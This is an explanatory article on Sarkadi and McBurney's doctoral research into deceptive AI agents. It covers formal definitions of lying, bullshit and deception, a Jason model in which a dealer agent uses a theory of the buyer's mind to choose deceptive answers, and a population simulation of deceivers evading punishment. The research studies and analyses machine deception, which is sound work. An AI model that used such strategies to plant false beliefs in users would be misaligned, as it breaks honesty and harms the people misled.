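# Peter McBurney, Stefan Sarkadi and the King's College London doctoral research on deceptive AI

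## The doctoral project and its definitions of dishonesty

Research on deceptive AI concerns computer programs that cause people or other programs to hold false beliefs, and how someone might detect the deception. Stefan Sarkadi did a doctorate on this subject between 2016 and 2020 in the Department of Informatics at King's College London. His supervisor was Peter McBurney, a professor of computer science whose interests, according to King's College London's *Peter McBurney* page, include argumentation, autonomous agents and agent communication. They worked on multi-agent systems, in which software agents act on their own and interact with one another. Such an agent might bid in an auction or negotiate the price of a used car. The project produced a set of definitions of machine dishonesty, a program in which one agent deceives another, and a simulation of how deception spreads through a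 population.

### The people, the plan and the thesis

McBurney's page of collaborators at King's College London lists Sarkadi as a 2020 PhD and names three co-supervisors: Simon Parsons, Martin Chapman and Matthew Moran. Parsons had been writing with McBurney about formal dialogues between agents since the early 2000s. Chapman had completed a doctorate under McBurney in 2016, with a thesis called "Cyber Hide-and-Seek". Both co-wrote the project's main journal paper of 2019. Moran did not co-write any of the papers in Sarkadi's *Publications* list.

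Sarkadi came to computer science from philosophy. He took his first degree at the West University of Timisoara in Romania, then a master's in cognitive science at Edinburgh. His master's dissertation, according to King's College London's *Stefan Sarkadi* record, was "Artificial Qualia: What is it like to be a robot?". He traces his interest in deceptive machines to reading Alan Turing as an undergraduate. In Turing's 1950 imitation game, one player tries to make an interrogator misjudge who is who, so a machine that plays well is, in a modest way, deceiving the interrogator.

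In July 2018, Sarkadi set out his plan in *Deception*, a two-page doctoral paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. He argued that a theory of communication is incomplete without deception, and that an AI meant to emulate human thinking would have to be capable of it. He also argued that machines might some day develop their own reasons to deceive, and that people who understood the reasoning involved would be better able to stop them. He planned to have agents that deceive interact with agents that detect deception, in scenarios drawn from historical cases, and to observe what emerged. He hoped to classify types of deception, lay foundations for both kinds of agent, and give intelligence analysts tools for their work. This last aim fits his affiliations, which included the Cyber Security Research Group in King's Department of War Studies, according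 to *About me*, a page from his time as a doctoral candidate.

The day after the Stockholm conference closed, Sarkadi began a three-month visit to the Scalable Cooperation Group at the MIT Media Lab, which ended on 20 October 2018. By November 2019 his stated aims had widened. In *Deceptive Autonomous Agents*, a presentation to a defence and security doctoral symposium, Sarkadi (2020) proposed to study both how to engineer deceptive agents and how they might affect the common good. The 2018 plan had not mentioned the common good, which became the subject of the population simulation.

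The thesis has the same title as the 2018 paper, "Deception". McBurney dates the degree to 2020, while HIDE Lab, Sarkadi's later research group, lists the thesis under 2021, probably because of the usual delay between finishing a doctorate and depositing the text. According to HIDE Lab's *Projects* page, its research question was how to model deceptive agents in a way that adds to human understanding of them without adding to the risks. King's College London's *Stefan Sarkadi* biography calls the thesis the "first full computational treatment" of machines that deceive, and places it where AI meets philosophy and psychology. That claim depends on the word "full", because Sarkadi's own 2018 paper cites a cognitive model of deception from 1987 and several formal logics of dishonesty from the 2010s, and the project relies heavily on those logics.

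### Agents with beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Sarkadi built his deceivers as BDI agents, which are programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are stored logical statements that the program treats as true, desires are states of affairs it is set to bring about, and intentions are courses of action it has committed to. If a car-dealing agent has stored the statement "the Renault is safe", researchers say that it believes the Renault is safe, and they need not suppose that the program experiences anything. Sarkadi preferred this design to methods that work from behavioural data alone because deception is hard to describe without mentioning what the deceiver thinks and wants.

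An agent can have beliefs about another agent. If B(a, p) means "agent a believes p", then B(dealer, B(buyer, p)) means that the dealer believes, rightly or wrongly, that the buyer believes p. A set of such beliefs is a theory of mind, a term from psychology for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people. Psychologists disagree about how people do this. Theory-theory holds that a person has something like a small theory of what others believe and tests it against evidence. Simulation theory holds that people imagine themselves in another person's position and reason from there. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) draws on both accounts, which a programmed agent can easily combine. The dealer starts with a list of what the buyer believes, adds the sentence it is considering saying, and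 works out what the buyer would then conclude.

McBurney's group had already done related work. In 2015 Christos Hadjinikolis, whose supervisors included McBurney, finished a King's doctorate on persuasion dialogues in which an agent models its opponent. Sarkadi and colleagues cite Hadjinikolis's work as a sign that machines can form such models.

### Lying in a dialogue game

The supervisors' earlier research precisely defined what it means for one program to say something to another. In a dialogue game, two agents take turns making moves from a fixed list, such as asserting a statement, accepting it, asking whether it is true, or challenging the other agent to give reasons. Each agent has a private store of beliefs and a public "commitment store", which holds the statements it has made and must be ready to defend. Rules determine when a move is legal and how it changes the stores. McBurney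 and Parsons published a general framework for such games in 2002.

In the versions that Parsons and others had developed by then, an agent could not lie. It could assert p only if it had an argument for p, drawn from its own beliefs or from what the other agent had already said in public. Parsons relaxed this rule in *When is it okay to lie?*, a 2004 workshop paper with Sklar and Davies, two colleagues at Columbia University. They had in mind teachers who give a wrong answer so that pupils will object to it, and buyers who conceal how much they can pay. Adding a separate "lie" move would give the liar away, because the other player can see the type of each move. So they let the agent lie using the ordinary assertion move, under different conditions. The agent keeps an extra set of statements, J, which it does not believe but can use as support. It may assert p as a lie when its beliefs and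 the other agent's public statements together support not-p, but adding J makes them support p. If the hearer challenges the lie, the agent answers with reasons drawn from J.

Sklar and colleagues argued that finding support for a lie is generally no harder, computationally, than finding support for a truth. The difficulty comes afterwards, because every lie goes into the commitment store and the agent's later statements have to agree with it. One challenge may force a second lie, and then a third. So they had the agent keep a separate J for each partner, to remember what it had told whom, and gave each lie a lifetime that ends when the agent retracts it.

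One of their test cases was a car market, adapted from a 2003 paper on purchase negotiations by McBurney, Parsons and others. The buyer lies by understating her budget, hiding a weakness for small red sports cars, or pretending that a price is so high that talks must end. The formal model doesn't represent how the hearer will interpret the lie, because J records only the liar's own inventions. Sklar and colleagues remark that an agent that chooses its justifications well may escape detection. To choose well, however, the agent would need some idea of what the hearer already knows.

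Sarkadi brought dialogue games into his doctoral work. With McBurney and Parsons he wrote "Deceptive Storytelling in Artificial Dialogue Games" for a symposium on story-enabled intelligence at Stanford in March 2019. His later fellowship project, "Enhancing deception analysis with storytelling AI", continued the thesis and its storytelling theme. In June 2020 he contributed a short entry, "Argumentation-based dialogue games for modelling deception", to *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, a volume of doctoral research that he also helped to edit. In it, Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020) thank Parsons for advice and guidance on the project.

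Another entry in the same handbook, by Federico Castagna, also a student of McBurney's, shows how a game of this kind can expose a false story. A prosecutor asks a Mr Corleone about 20 million dollars in his account. Corleone says he inherited it from his aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor supposes this is true, without accepting it, and points out that Mary Corleone died three years ago according to the records. Corleone replies that he meant a different relative, Mary Rossi. The prosecutor supposes that too, and finds no record that she existed. Castagna is interested in the logic of supposing an opponent's premises and does not present the case as a model of deception, but it illustrates fairly well the cascade that Sklar and colleagues describe, in which each lie needs another to support it.

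### What the dealer knows about the Renault

The project's definitions come from *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper given in Stockholm in the same week as Sarkadi's doctoral paper. Its lead author, Alison Panisson, was then a doctoral student at PUCRS, a university in Porto Alegre, Brazil, working on argumentation, trust and theory of mind. The paper distinguishes three kinds of dishonesty and illustrates them with a car dealer. The dealer knows that a certain Renault is unsafe, does not know whether the car is fast, and knows what the buyer will infer from each possible answer.

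Lying is saying the opposite of what one believes to be true. If the buyer asks whether the Renault is safe and the dealer says yes while believing it is not, the dealer has lied. Bullshit, a technical term in this research, is asserting something without knowing whether it is true. If the buyer asks whether the car is fast and the dealer says yes without knowing, that is bullshit, even if the car is fast. Both classifications depend only on what the dealer believes and says, not on the buyer's opinions.

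Deception, by contrast, means intentionally causing another agent to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal, which for the dealer is a sale. The buyer's reasoning matters here because the dealer may never state the false belief. Suppose the buyer assumes that any car with six airbags is safe, and the Renault has six airbags but bad brakes. By truthfully mentioning the airbags, the dealer can lead the buyer to infer that the car is safe, which the dealer knows is false.

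Sarkadi's doctoral paper gives a neater case, which also applies to the showroom. A target convinced that the deceiver is a liar will believe the opposite of whatever the deceiver says. A dealer facing such a buyer can truthfully say that the Renault is unsafe, and the buyer will conclude that it is safe. The same sentence would be honest advice to a trusting buyer. The two cases differ only in the dealer's model of the buyer and how the dealer uses it.

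Sarkadi and colleagues made this requirement explicit in 2019. They argued that if the deceiver has no theory of the target's mind, a false belief that the target forms does not result from the deceiver's reasoning and should not count as deception. A dealer that tells everyone the number of airbags, with no idea what anyone makes of it, may mislead a buyer by accident. The condition seems right for deception as they define it, but it excludes a program that reliably produces false beliefs, and benefits from them, without representing anyone's beliefs.

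The wording of the definitions took some time to settle. In the doctoral paper, Sarkadi describes lying as saying that something is true when it is false, which taken literally would make every honest mistake a lie. The definition by belief is better. The same paper offers a first formal sketch of deception, in which the deceiver wants the target to believe q, knows that p is false, knows that the target accepts "if p then q", and therefore says p. This is deception by lying, but the sketch omits the condition that the deceiver thinks q is false. The 2019 definition adds that condition and the further goal.

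### The debt to earlier logics of dishonesty

Much of this has a source that the King's and PUCRS authors acknowledge. Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada, two computer scientists, had been publishing formal accounts of dishonest agents since about 2009, sometimes together and sometimes apart, and the 2019 paper points readers to them for the differences between lies, bullshit and deception. The fullest statement is that of Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, who built a logic with operators for belief, intention and communication. Let I(a, p) mean that a intends p, and C(a, b, p) that a communicates p to b. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", their two basic definitions are:

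- Lie: C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p))
- Bullshit: C(a, b, p) ∧ ¬B(a, p) ∧ ¬B(a, ¬p)

They take the idea of the bullshitter from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and define it as someone who has no belief either way about what they say. Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends stocks without knowing whether they are a good idea. The Renault example uses essentially the same definition of bullshit.

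Sakama and colleagues' definition of a lie has a third clause, absent from the dealer's lie, which requires the liar to intend the hearer to believe the statement. They included it so that jokes and metaphors would not count as lies. The clause weakens the claim that lying takes no model of the hearer, because the liar's intention already involves the hearer's belief. In one of their cases, a crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot hope that the agent will believe this, but he can hope the agent will believe that the boss does, so his intention concerns the agent's belief about the boss's own belief. Sarkadi's contrast between lying and deception therefore holds for the minimal definition of lying that he uses, but less clearly for the fuller one that philosophers tend to prefer.

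The nearest forerunner of the car dealer is what Sakama and colleagues call a lie with an objective. A salesperson wants a customer to reach the conclusion "buy", doubts that the customer has reached it yet, and believes that the customer would do so on hearing that the product is of high quality. The salesperson thinks the quality is poor and says that it is high. In symbols, with p for the quality claim and q for the objective:

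I(a, B(b, q)) ∧ ¬B(a, B(b, q)) ∧ B(a, B(b, p → q)) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ C(a, b, p)

The third term is a small theory of mind, and it plays the same role as the dealer's knowledge of the buyer in the later paper. The two notions still differ in what the speaker must disbelieve. In a lie with an objective, the speaker must disbelieve the statement, while the objective may be true, false or, like "buy", hardly something that can be either. In deception as the King's and PUCRS authors understand it, the deceiver must disbelieve the conclusion it wants to bring about, but it can say anything to do so.

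This also explains why deception is not a third category alongside lying and bullshit. Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever a speaker communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it, the act is sincere, a lie or bullshit. The dealer can deceive in any of these ways. It can mention the airbags sincerely, lie about the brakes, or claim that the car is fast without knowing whether it is, to a buyer who thinks that fast cars are well made. It can also deceive by silence, which the 2014 logic treats separately as withholding information, where the speaker believes something, does not say it, and intends the hearer not to believe it.

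In the earlier logic, Sakama and colleagues chose not to model how a hearer's beliefs change on receiving a message, because whether a statement is a lie depends only on the speaker. A formula that describes only the speaker cannot show whether anyone has been deceived, since that depends on the hearer. Panisson, Sarkadi and their co-authors wrote their agents in Jason, a programming language in which a message changes the beliefs of the agent that receives it.

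## How one agent deceives another

The dishonest agents in the 2018 workshop paper were certain of what the buyer believed and how the buyer would reason. A real dealer has to guess at both. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues added this uncertainty in their 2019 paper in *AI Communications*. They call the deceiver Donald and the target Ivan. Ivan asks Donald a yes-or-no question, Donald chooses an answer, and Ivan draws a conclusion from it.

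In Sarkadi and colleagues' car example, Ivan asks whether a certain BMW is safe. Donald thinks the car is neither safe nor worth buying, but wants Ivan to believe it is worth buying, and believes Ivan would infer this if he thought it was safe. Donald can therefore get Ivan to believe this by saying the car is safe, which is a lie. The researchers note that the deception involves a lie because of how they set up the example. If Donald believed the car was safe but still thought it wasn't worth buying, the deceptive answer would be the truth, as with the airbags on the Renault.

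### Borrowings from research on human deception

The model draws on two theories from communication research. One is Interpersonal Deception Theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996 and which treats deception as an exchange in which each party reacts to the other. Sarkadi and colleagues took three constraints from it: how far the target trusts the deceiver, how skilled the parties are at deceiving and detecting, and cognitive load, which is how much information each has to keep in mind. A deceiver under heavy load is more likely to give something away. Sarkadi and colleagues included trust and skill in the model but left cognitive load for future work.

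The other theory, *Information Manipulation Theory 2* (McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014), describes deception as covert manipulation of information, and as a kind of problem-solving in which a speaker looks for something quick and workable to say. Sarkadi and colleagues took two mental processes from it. In *pars pro toto*, "the part for the whole", a speaker picks just enough information to convey a larger meaning. This became Donald's procedure for choosing an answer. In *totum ex parte*, "the whole from the part", a hearer rebuilds that meaning from the speaker's words and the context, which became Ivan's procedure for interpreting the answer.

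The borrowing is fairly limited. Burgoon and Buller want researchers to look beyond goals and mental abilities to what two people visibly do when they interact. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues paired friends and strangers for interviews in which some interviewees lied and some interviewers had reason to be suspicious. Participants perceived deceit and suspicion when they were present. Donald and Ivan exchange only one question and one answer, so nothing like that can happen between them. McCornack and colleagues set out propositions about when the intention to deceive arises in relation to speaking. For Donald this is fixed in advance, because its desire is in place before Ivan asks.

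Sarkadi and colleagues call the two theories solid, but the first formal test of Information Manipulation Theory 2 came seven years later, in *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026). Morrison and colleagues predicted that deceivers would say false things more often than obscure ones, and obscure things more often than irrelevant ones. They also predicted that the more problematic a piece of information was, the more likely deceivers would be to falsify it. Data from two institutions supported both predictions. These results have little bearing on Donald, which can only say yes or no.

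### What must hold before Ivan asks

Sarkadi and colleagues set three preconditions for a deceptive interaction. One is that Ivan must know that it lacks some information, here whether the BMW is safe. They regard this condition as weak, since it mainly gives Ivan a reason to ask. A dealer could also volunteer a fact the buyer had never thought about.

Ivan must also not already hold the belief that Donald wants it to reach, which is a much more restrictive condition. Donald could not cause Ivan to believe that the BMW was worth buying if Ivan already believed it. If Ivan believed the opposite, it would have to choose which belief to keep, and Donald would have to predict its choice. Sarkadi and colleagues found such cases interesting but left them out, so the model does not cover a buyer who has already read a bad review of the car.

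Finally, Donald must have a theory of Ivan's mind, the requirement that rules out accidental deception.

### Storing another agent's beliefs in Jason

Donald's method of representing Ivan comes from two papers that the King's and PUCRS authors presented at the Agreement Technologies conference in Bergen in December 2018. In *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (2018), Panisson, Sarkadi and their co-authors gave rules for how agents build models of each other as they talk. When one agent tells another something, the speaker records that the hearer now probably believes it, and the hearer records that the speaker believes it. An agent that asks a question reveals that it wants to know the answer.

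A companion paper attached a number to each such record. For the speaker, the number is the reliability of the communication channel, and for the hearer it is trust in the speaker. Repetition increases certainty, and in the paper's example the agent averages the numbers and adds 0.1 for each message, up to a maximum of 1. A speaker that sends the same message twice over a channel with a reliability of 0.9 gets 0.9 + 0.2, which is capped at 1, so it becomes certain that the hearer believes the message. This rule may be adequate for students who cooperate on a seminar, as in the paper, but it would be a poor one for a deceiver, because repeating a claim is no evidence that anyone has accepted it.

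The 2019 paper keeps the representation but not this way of calculating certainty. In Jason, Donald's model of Ivan consists of ordinary stored statements such as these:

- `believes(ivan, safe(bmw))`: Ivan believes the BMW is safe.
- `¬believes(ivan, safe(bmw))`: Ivan does not believe the BMW is safe.
- `believes(ivan, inference(buy(bmw), safe(bmw)))`: Ivan would infer that the BMW is worth buying from its being safe.

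Donald reasons with them using a general rule. If Ivan can infer C from P, and Ivan believes P, then Ivan believes C. Donald can also work backwards from the conclusion it wants Ivan to reach to the belief that Ivan still lacks. Donald records Ivan's ignorance about the car's safety as two statements, that Ivan does not believe the car is safe and that Ivan does not believe it is unsafe. Having no record at all would mean that Donald does not know what Ivan believes.

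Jason also labels each belief with its source. If Donald tells Ivan that the car is safe and Ivan accepts it, Ivan stores `safe(bmw)[source(donald)]`. Another rule lets Ivan infer that Donald believes anything labelled with Donald as its source.

### From the question to the conclusion

When Ivan asks about the BMW, Donald simulates Ivan's reasoning for each answer it could give and checks whether q follows. It finds that q follows from "The BMW is safe" but not from "The BMW is not safe", because Donald has no record of Ivan inferring anything from the second answer. In both simulations Donald assumes that Ivan will believe the answer, an assumption that Sarkadi and colleagues call the Trust Rule.

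Once Donald has found that answering p would produce the belief it wants, it estimates its chance of success. If the estimate meets a minimum that depends on Donald's character, Donald says p. Otherwise it gives up the attempt.

The paper gives two slightly different accounts of what Donald does when it gives up on deceiving Ivan. In the pseudocode, Donald chooses at random among the answers that would not lead Ivan to q. In the Jason rules, Donald answers truthfully or admits that it does not know. The difference does not matter for the BMW, where the only harmless answer is the true one, but it matters a lot for the Renault, whose six airbags are misleading. If Ivan asked whether the Renault has six airbags and Donald doubted that it could deceive Ivan, Donald would lie and deny them under the pseudocode. Under the Jason rules, it would confirm them, which is the answer that deceives Ivan,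 so falling back on honesty prevents deception only where the deception would have required a lie.

Ivan now interprets the answer by comparing its trust in Donald with a minimum of its own. If its trust is high enough, Ivan adds the answer to its beliefs, and if not, it assumes that Donald is lying and adds the opposite. It then draws whatever conclusion follows. Ivan does not simulate Donald or consider why Donald might have given this answer. Sarkadi and colleagues leave to future work a version of Ivan that could do this to detect deception.

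An agent that reverses an answer it distrusts still records the speaker as the source. If Donald says the BMW is unsafe and Ivan distrusts his answer, Ivan stores "the BMW is safe" with Donald as the source. By the rule about sources, Ivan can then infer that Donald believes the car is safe. That inference would be reasonable if Donald were lying, but here he has told the truth, so Ivan is wrong about both the car and what Donald believes.

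### How Donald estimates its chances

Donald's estimate combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- P(α) is trust, the degree to which Ivan trusts what Donald says.
- P(β) is communicative skill, Donald's ability to read Ivan's trust.
- P(γ) is confidence, how sure Donald is of its model of Ivan's beliefs.

The estimated chance of success is their product:

P(θ) = P(α) × P(β) × P(γ)

A reckless Donald attempts deception if P(θ) is at least 0.25, and a cautious Donald only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical Ivan only if it is at least 0.75.

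Under these thresholds, a cautious Donald tells the truth even when all three numbers are 0.9, because the estimate is only about 0.73. In the BMW example all three are 0.8, which gives 0.51, but Donald is reckless, so it lies. Ivan is sceptical, but its trust of 0.8 is enough for it to believe the lie and conclude that it should buy the car.

Sarkadi and colleagues did not measure any of these numbers, and they say they offer no method for computing them. They wanted to show that deception can be modelled once some values are given. The formula is also open to question. Skill at reading trust should make Donald's estimate more accurate, whether higher or lower, but multiplying by skill can only lower it. A Donald with little skill will therefore mistake a trusting buyer for a suspicious one, but the model cannot represent a salesman who wrongly thinks a buyer trusts him.

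### The four pairings

For their step-by-step run, Sarkadi and colleagues set trust at 0.4, skill at 0.8 and confidence at 0.8. Donald's estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, which they round to 0.26. They work through the pairing of a cautious Donald with a sceptical Ivan in detail, and the outcomes of the other three pairings follow from the thresholds.

| Donald | Ivan | Donald's answer | Ivan's belief about p | Does Ivan conclude q? |
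|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | Not p (true) | p | Yes, though Donald made no attempt |
| Cautious | Credulous | Not p (true) | Not p | No |
| Reckless | Sceptical | p (a lie) | Not p | No, the lie fails |
| Reckless | Credulous | p (a lie) | p | Yes, the lie succeeds |

The cautious Donald plans to say p, finds that 0.26 is well short of 0.75, and tells the truth instead. A credulous Ivan needs a trust of only 0.25, so it believes the truth and is not deceived. A sceptical Ivan has too little trust at 0.4, so it reverses the true answer and believes that the car is safe, as Donald wanted. When a reckless Donald lies, the credulous Ivan is deceived and the sceptical Ivan is not, because it reverses the lie.

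The results for a reckless Donald hold only narrowly, because the estimate of 0.256 is just above 0.25. If his skill were 0.78 instead of 0.8, the estimate would fall just below 0.25 and he would tell the truth as well. The sceptic, rather than the credulous Ivan, would then end up with the false belief.

The estimate does not correspond to any success rate either, because nothing in the model happens by chance. With these figures, a lie always works on a credulous Ivan and always fails on a sceptical one. Donald does not know which Ivan it is facing, and the formula has no term for that uncertainty.

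Sarkadi and colleagues then listed the outcomes for every range of trust and estimated success. Their tables have sixteen rows, three of which they mark as impossible because Donald's estimate depends on Ivan's trust. In eight of the remaining thirteen, Ivan comes to believe q. Donald lies successfully in four of these, and in the other four he answers truthfully but Ivan concludes the opposite.

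The estimate can never exceed Ivan's trust, so several results can be worked out without running the program. A cautious Donald lies only when trust is at least 0.75, which is enough for even a sceptical Ivan to believe the lie, so his lies never fail. A reckless Donald's lies to a credulous Ivan never fail either, for the same reason. Only a reckless Donald's lies to a sceptical Ivan can fail.

These results list possible cases, so the number of rows that end in deception doesn't measure how often deception would occur among people or programs. Sarkadi and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Micah Clark, whose 2010 doctoral thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described a "lying machine" that produces fallacious arguments. Clark tested the machine's arguments on people. Sarkadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can analyse deceptive machines without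 user studies. They can trace every outcome to a rule, but they can't show that a person in Ivan's place would follow those rules.

### Unintended deception

Sarkadi and colleagues call the case of the cautious Donald and the sceptical Ivan unintended deception, and consider it their most significant result. They conclude that sceptical agents are prone to deceive themselves and may help deceivers who have made no effort. They suggest that such a deceiver would get its reward without effort, although the model contains no rewards or costs.

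The result depends entirely on Ivan believing the opposite of an answer it distrusts. If Ivan suspended judgement instead, it would remain ignorant about the car's safety and have no grounds for concluding q. All four cases of unintended deception would disappear, and the reckless Donald's lie to the sceptic would still fail. The paper's Jason agents can represent ignorance, so they could have been programmed to do this.

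If Ivan's trust is the probability that Donald's answer is true, it is reasonable for Ivan to believe the opposite of an answer with a trust of 0.4, since that answer is more likely false than true. But a sceptical Ivan believes the opposite of any answer with a trust below 0.75. With a trust of 0.7, it rejects an answer it thinks is probably true and adopts one it thinks is probably false. This odd kind of scepticism goes well beyond demanding strong evidence.

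A credulous Ivan also reverses a true answer if its trust falls below 0.25, and the tables record this as deception too, though the authors discuss only the sceptical cases. A sceptical Ivan reverses true answers more often because its threshold is higher.

A human buyer would probably notice that a dealer who wants to sell a BMW has no obvious reason to invent the claim that it is unsafe, so the dealer's warning deserves more belief than a recommendation. Ivan cannot reason this way because it never considers what Donald wants. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, agents learn scepticism rather than follow a fixed rule of reversing what they are told. A buyer and a seller, each able to model how the other models it, learn by reinforcement to maximise their rewards. The buyers learn to hide their preferences, and the suspicious sellers learn to reinterpret what the buyers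 do.

The name "unintended deception" is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. Its definition of deception requires intent, which would make the name a contradiction. Its separate definition of *successful* deception requires only that Ivan reach a conclusion that Donald desires and thinks false, and the cautious Donald's case meets that test. In BDI terms, Donald has the desire but has dropped the plan that would have made it an intention. The reasoning behind the third precondition also rules the case out, because Donald's deceptive reasoning did not produce Ivan's false belief. It would be more accurate to say that Ivan makes a mistake that happens to suit Donald.

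A weaker version of the finding still holds. A dealer can steer a buyer who always believes the opposite of what it says as easily as one who believes everything, provided it knows which kind of buyer it has. Donald cannot plan to say the opposite of what it wants Ivan to believe, a trick described in Sarkadi's 2018 doctoral paper, because it always assumes in its simulations that Ivan will believe the answer. To do this on purpose, Donald would have to model what Ivan thinks of Donald. Sarkadi and colleagues call this higher-order theory of mind and left it out of the 2019 model, though a later simulation, *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, compares agents with different levels of it.

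## How deception spreads through a population of agents

The 2019 model ends after one question and one answer, so it cannot show whether deceivers prosper once other agents can see what they earn and copy them. Sarkadi studied this with McBurney, Parsons and two researchers affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, Alex Rutherford and Iyad Rahwan. Their 2021 paper, *The evolution of deception*, simulates a population of 100 agents in which honest, openly selfish and deceptive strategies compete. Sarkadi and Rutherford developed the model and wrote the code, and the other three supervised the findings.

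The paper treats knowledge as a public good, since everyone gains from a shared stock of accurate information, including people who add nothing to it. A cooperator shares truthful information, a defector openly shares none, and a deceiver supplies untruthful information while appearing to cooperate. Sarkadi and colleagues asked whether deception breaks down cooperation in societies that already punish free-riders, and what might restore cooperation.

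These deceivers are much simpler than Donald. They have no beliefs and no model of anyone else's mind, and "deceiver" is only a label for a strategy with certain payoffs. By the project's own 2019 definition, no agent in the simulation deceives another. The simulation tests whether free-riding is a successful strategy when agents can hide it by giving up some of their payoff.

### The game and its players

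Each game involves five agents drawn from the 100. An agent can contribute 1 unit to a pool, which the program triples and shares equally among the participants. If all five contribute, each receives 3, for a gain of 2. If one withholds its unit, everyone receives 2.4, so the free-rider gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. Withholding always earns an agent more than contributing, but if everyone withholds, nobody gets anything.

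An agent can also stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 0.3. This option comes from the model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010), which Sarkadi and colleagues used as their baseline. It lets a population escape universal defection. Defectors earn more than cooperators, non-participants earn more than defectors when nobody contributes, and a few cooperators do well when most others stay out. Without punishment, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

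The baseline model also has two kinds of punisher, and both contribute to the pool. Peer-punishers fine defectors individually after the game, and each fine of 0.7 costs the punisher 0.7. Pool-punishers pay 0.7 into a punishment fund beforehand, whether or not anyone defects. Sigmund and colleagues compare this to paying for a police force.

Peer and pool punishers cannot punish deceivers, because deceivers look like cooperators. So Sarkadi and colleagues added interrogators, which lose 0.5 from their payoff for every cooperator or deceiver they question and lose more when they punish the deceivers they expose. They also added two hybrids that combine interrogation with punishment, one with peer punishment and one with pool punishment. Ordinary cooperators contribute a tax of 0.5 towards all this enforcement.

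### How agents change strategy

Agents mostly change strategy by copying others that earn more, which the paper calls social learning. In the baseline model, an agent with payoff P₁ copies one with payoff P₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−s(P₂ − P₁)])

where s is the strength of imitation. At s = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as s approaches infinity it always copies the higher earner. An agent also occasionally switches to a random strategy, with a probability of 0.001, which lets a strategy reappear after it has died out.

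Sarkadi and colleagues compared infinite s, which they call strong social learning, with s = 1000, which they call weak or intermediate. The second label is misleading under the baseline formula, because at s = 1000 an agent has a more than 99.99% chance of copying another that earns 0.01 more. The two settings differ noticeably only when payoffs are within a few thousandths of each other.

They ran six games with different sets of strategies, each at both learning strengths. Each combination had 1,000 runs of 100,000 games. The first run started with 100 defectors, and each later run started with the population from the end of the previous run.

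### The cost of deceiving

A deceiver pays nothing into the pool, but keeping up the pretence has a cost:

- Cognitive load = agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)
- Leakage = interrogators × (1 − skill) × penalty for deception

Cognitive load and leakage both come from Interpersonal Deception Theory, though the 2019 model did not include cognitive load. Leakage is the evidence a deceiver gives away to interrogators.

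The concept of trust used here comes from Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually right, but it leaves people open to occasional deceit. Sarkadi and colleagues define trust as a property of the whole population, measured by the share of agents that are not open defectors.

Suppose 20 of the 100 agents are open defectors, so trust is 0.8. A deceiver must convince 70 agents, 10 of whom are interrogators, and the skill and penalty have the paper's standard values of 0.5 and 0.8. Cognitive load is 70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7, and leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. The model multiplies the total of 11 by 4/99 because an agent meets only four of the other 99 in a game. Deceiving therefore lowers the agent's payoff by about 0.44, less than half of what an honest agent gives up by contributing.

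Trust makes deception easier because agents that expect honesty take less effort to convince. With only 5 open defectors and the same 70 agents to convince, cognitive load would fall from 7 to 1.75. Greater skill reduces both terms in the calculation, and at perfect skill the cognitive load is zero however many interrogators there are.

Under the simulation's trust formula, only open defection lowers trust, so a population made up entirely of deceivers would have perfect trust. Truth-default theory, by contrast, holds that people stop presuming honesty when they have reason to suspect deceit.

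By comparison, interrogation greatly reduces an agent's payoff. Suppose the 70 agents in the example are 40 cooperators and 10 each of deceivers, interrogators and peer-punishers, and the remaining 10 agents stay out. Under the paper's formulas, an open defector earns about 1.71, a deceiver 1.54, a cooperator 0.97 and a peer-punisher 0.46. An interrogator loses 0.08, because questioning 50 agents reduces its payoff by more than its contribution to the pool does. Agents that copy higher earners will soon abandon interrogation.

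### The six games

The table gives average shares of the population. "Cooperators" covers every strategy that contributes to the pool, including punishers, interrogators and hybrids. "Free-riders" are defectors and deceivers, and the remaining agents do not take part.

| Who enforces the rules | Deceivers present? | Weaker learning: cooperators / free-riders | Strong learning: cooperators / free-riders |
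|---|---|---|---|
| Peer- and pool-punishers | No | 99% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| Peer- and pool-punishers | Yes | 19% / 62% | 20% / 62% |
| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 19% / 59% | 19% / 59% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% |
| Pool-punishing hybrids | Yes | 14% / 60% | 13% / 60% |
| Peer-punishing hybrids | Yes | 28% / 49% | 77% / 16% |

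Without deceivers, peer-punishers make up more than 99% of the population. When a deceiver appears among them, trust is perfect because there are no open defectors, and it loses nothing by deceiving because there are no interrogators. The deceiver earns about 3 per game and the peer-punishers about 2, so other agents copy it and the number of peer-punishers falls. This allows open defectors to return, and they end up slightly more common than deceivers, at 32% against 29%.

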